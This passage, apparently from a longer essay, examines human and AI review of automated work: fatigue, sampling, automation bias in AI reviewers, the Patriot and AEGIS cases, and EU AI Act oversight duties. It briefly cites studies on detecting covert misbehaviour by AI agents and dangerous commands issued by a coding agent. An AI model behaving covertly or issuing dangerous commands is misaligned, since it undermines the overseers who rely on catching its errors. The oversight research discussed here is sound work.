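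The improvement may have come from having a specific goal rather than from being accountable for the result, since people held accountable for accuracy also learn that accuracy matters more than speed. People held accountable for overall performance also did better, even though their goal was much less specific, which is some evidence against this explanation. Researchers could test it by giving one group the accuracy goal without holding them accountable for meeting it.

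An employer should specify what a reviewer is accountable for. A reviewer accountable only for the number of reports finished has a reason to skip checking references, while one accountable only for missed errors has a reason to reject too much. It is also unfair to hold reviewers accountable for errors if they cannot stop the work. Jarmak argues that a named reviewer must be able to reject the work, narrow it or ask for more evidence.

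### How much one person can review

Fatigue causes some of the missed errors, and rotating checkers can reduce it. Norman Mackworth's observers missed more signals after the first half-hour, so changing observers every half-hour might have helped. Rotation would have helped less with the testers who were shown dangerous commands from Claude Code, because they let most of those commands through even at the start of a session.

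The pathologists also moved further towards the AI's assessment when they were under time pressure. Jarmak cites an earlier pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

Employers can limit how much each person reviews, but they must also decide what happens to the remaining work. In a hypothetical example, 480 items arrive each day and a reviewer has four hours to check them. A five-minute check catches 80% of errors, while a 30-second glance catches 10%.

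| What the reviewer does | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|
| Glances at all 480 items | 10% |
| Checks 48 randomly chosen items properly | 8% |
| Properly checks 48 items that contain half of the errors | 40% |

Carefully checking a random tenth of the items catches no more errors than skimming all of them, though it gives a better estimate of the error rate. It catches more if reviewers instead choose the tenth where errors are most likely. If nobody knows where that is, the employer can hold back the 432 unchecked items, hire more reviewers or accept the errors.

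Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) that sent people selected cases of possible covert misbehaviour by AI agents. This increased the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket review, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But at that rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms, and a reviewer who has to clear them all may soon go back to glancing at each one.

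### An AI as second reviewer

An AI reviewer can defer to a machine much as people do, even though it doesn't get tired. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models look for security flaws in vulnerable and repaired versions of each piece of code. The models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. Some notes incorrectly described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

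False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The harm from false assurances resembles the mammography results, in which readers missed more cancers on films that the software had left unmarked. Developers who combine such tools should therefore worry most about the places the first tool marks as safe.

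Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first but failed on new code. A more elaborate method had the model check each note separately and then showed it which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when it was given false assurances. Another model's gain was smaller and could have been chance.

Using a bigger model as the second reviewer may not help. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a model's ability affects how easy its errors are to detect, and that larger checkers brought no benefit when the work came from a strong model.

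Cost and false alarms limit AI reviewers as well. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared programs that check citations and found that simple rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference, while language models cost about a hundred times as much. It concludes that language models are worth using mainly where bad references are common or where people filter out the false alarms.

An AI reviewer can still be much better than a person at a particular job. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. If their misses were unrelated, adding a person would have raised that share to only about 90.5%, so the person's time might be better spent on decisions the classifier was not built to make, such as whether the agent is doing the right task.

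### Patriot and AEGIS

How reviewers use a machine also depends on how their organisation trains them. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air-defence systems that can identify and fire at aircraft and missiles without human input, although a person can intervene. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used them.

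Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot units, since crews have little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of these, in which coalition aircraft were misidentified, killed three people. In some of the incidents, the system was not firing automatically, and a person had confirmed the wrong target.

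The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and a training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. But in 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the USS Vincennes, which had the AEGIS combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported that it was military and descending.

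We can't tell which policy is safer from a handful of incidents, especially when the services faced different threats and nobody has counted how often crews correctly overruled either system. The cases illustrate two opposite mistakes: accepting a machine's wrong answer and disregarding its right one. Teaching reviewers to distrust a machine may reduce the first mistake and increase the second. To reduce both, an organisation has to make it easier for reviewers to tell when the machine is wrong.

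### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
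- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them the necessary training, authority and support.

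These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The duty to remain aware of automation bias has the weakest experimental support, since training airline crews about it made no detectable difference. The two-person rule is more likely to work if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. Otherwise, each may leave the effort to the other, as people did when they shared the job of monitoring a machine.

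Ben Green objects to such requirements more generally. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He argued that the requirements then do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting their makers and users shift the blame to the person overseeing them. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say.

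Much of the evidence on reviewers supports the first part of this argument. If a government approves a dangerous system because it expects a person to catch the system's errors, and that person misses most of them, that expectation was wrong and the approval was unjustified.

But if the requirement were removed, a rejected job applicant would still face the same software, and nobody would have the authority to overrule it. Some errors are also easy for a person to recognise once the applicant points them out, even if a reviewer working through hundreds of files would have missed them. Article 14 sets requirements for the provider's design as well as for the overseer, so a regulator could object to a display that hides the evidence.

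Regulators could meet Green's demand for evidence and still keep the oversight requirement. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a regulator could ask providers to measure that share with seeded errors before they claim that people can oversee a system effectively. If the overseers failed the test, the provider would have to make the errors easier to find, add another safeguard, or stop counting human oversight as a safeguard.
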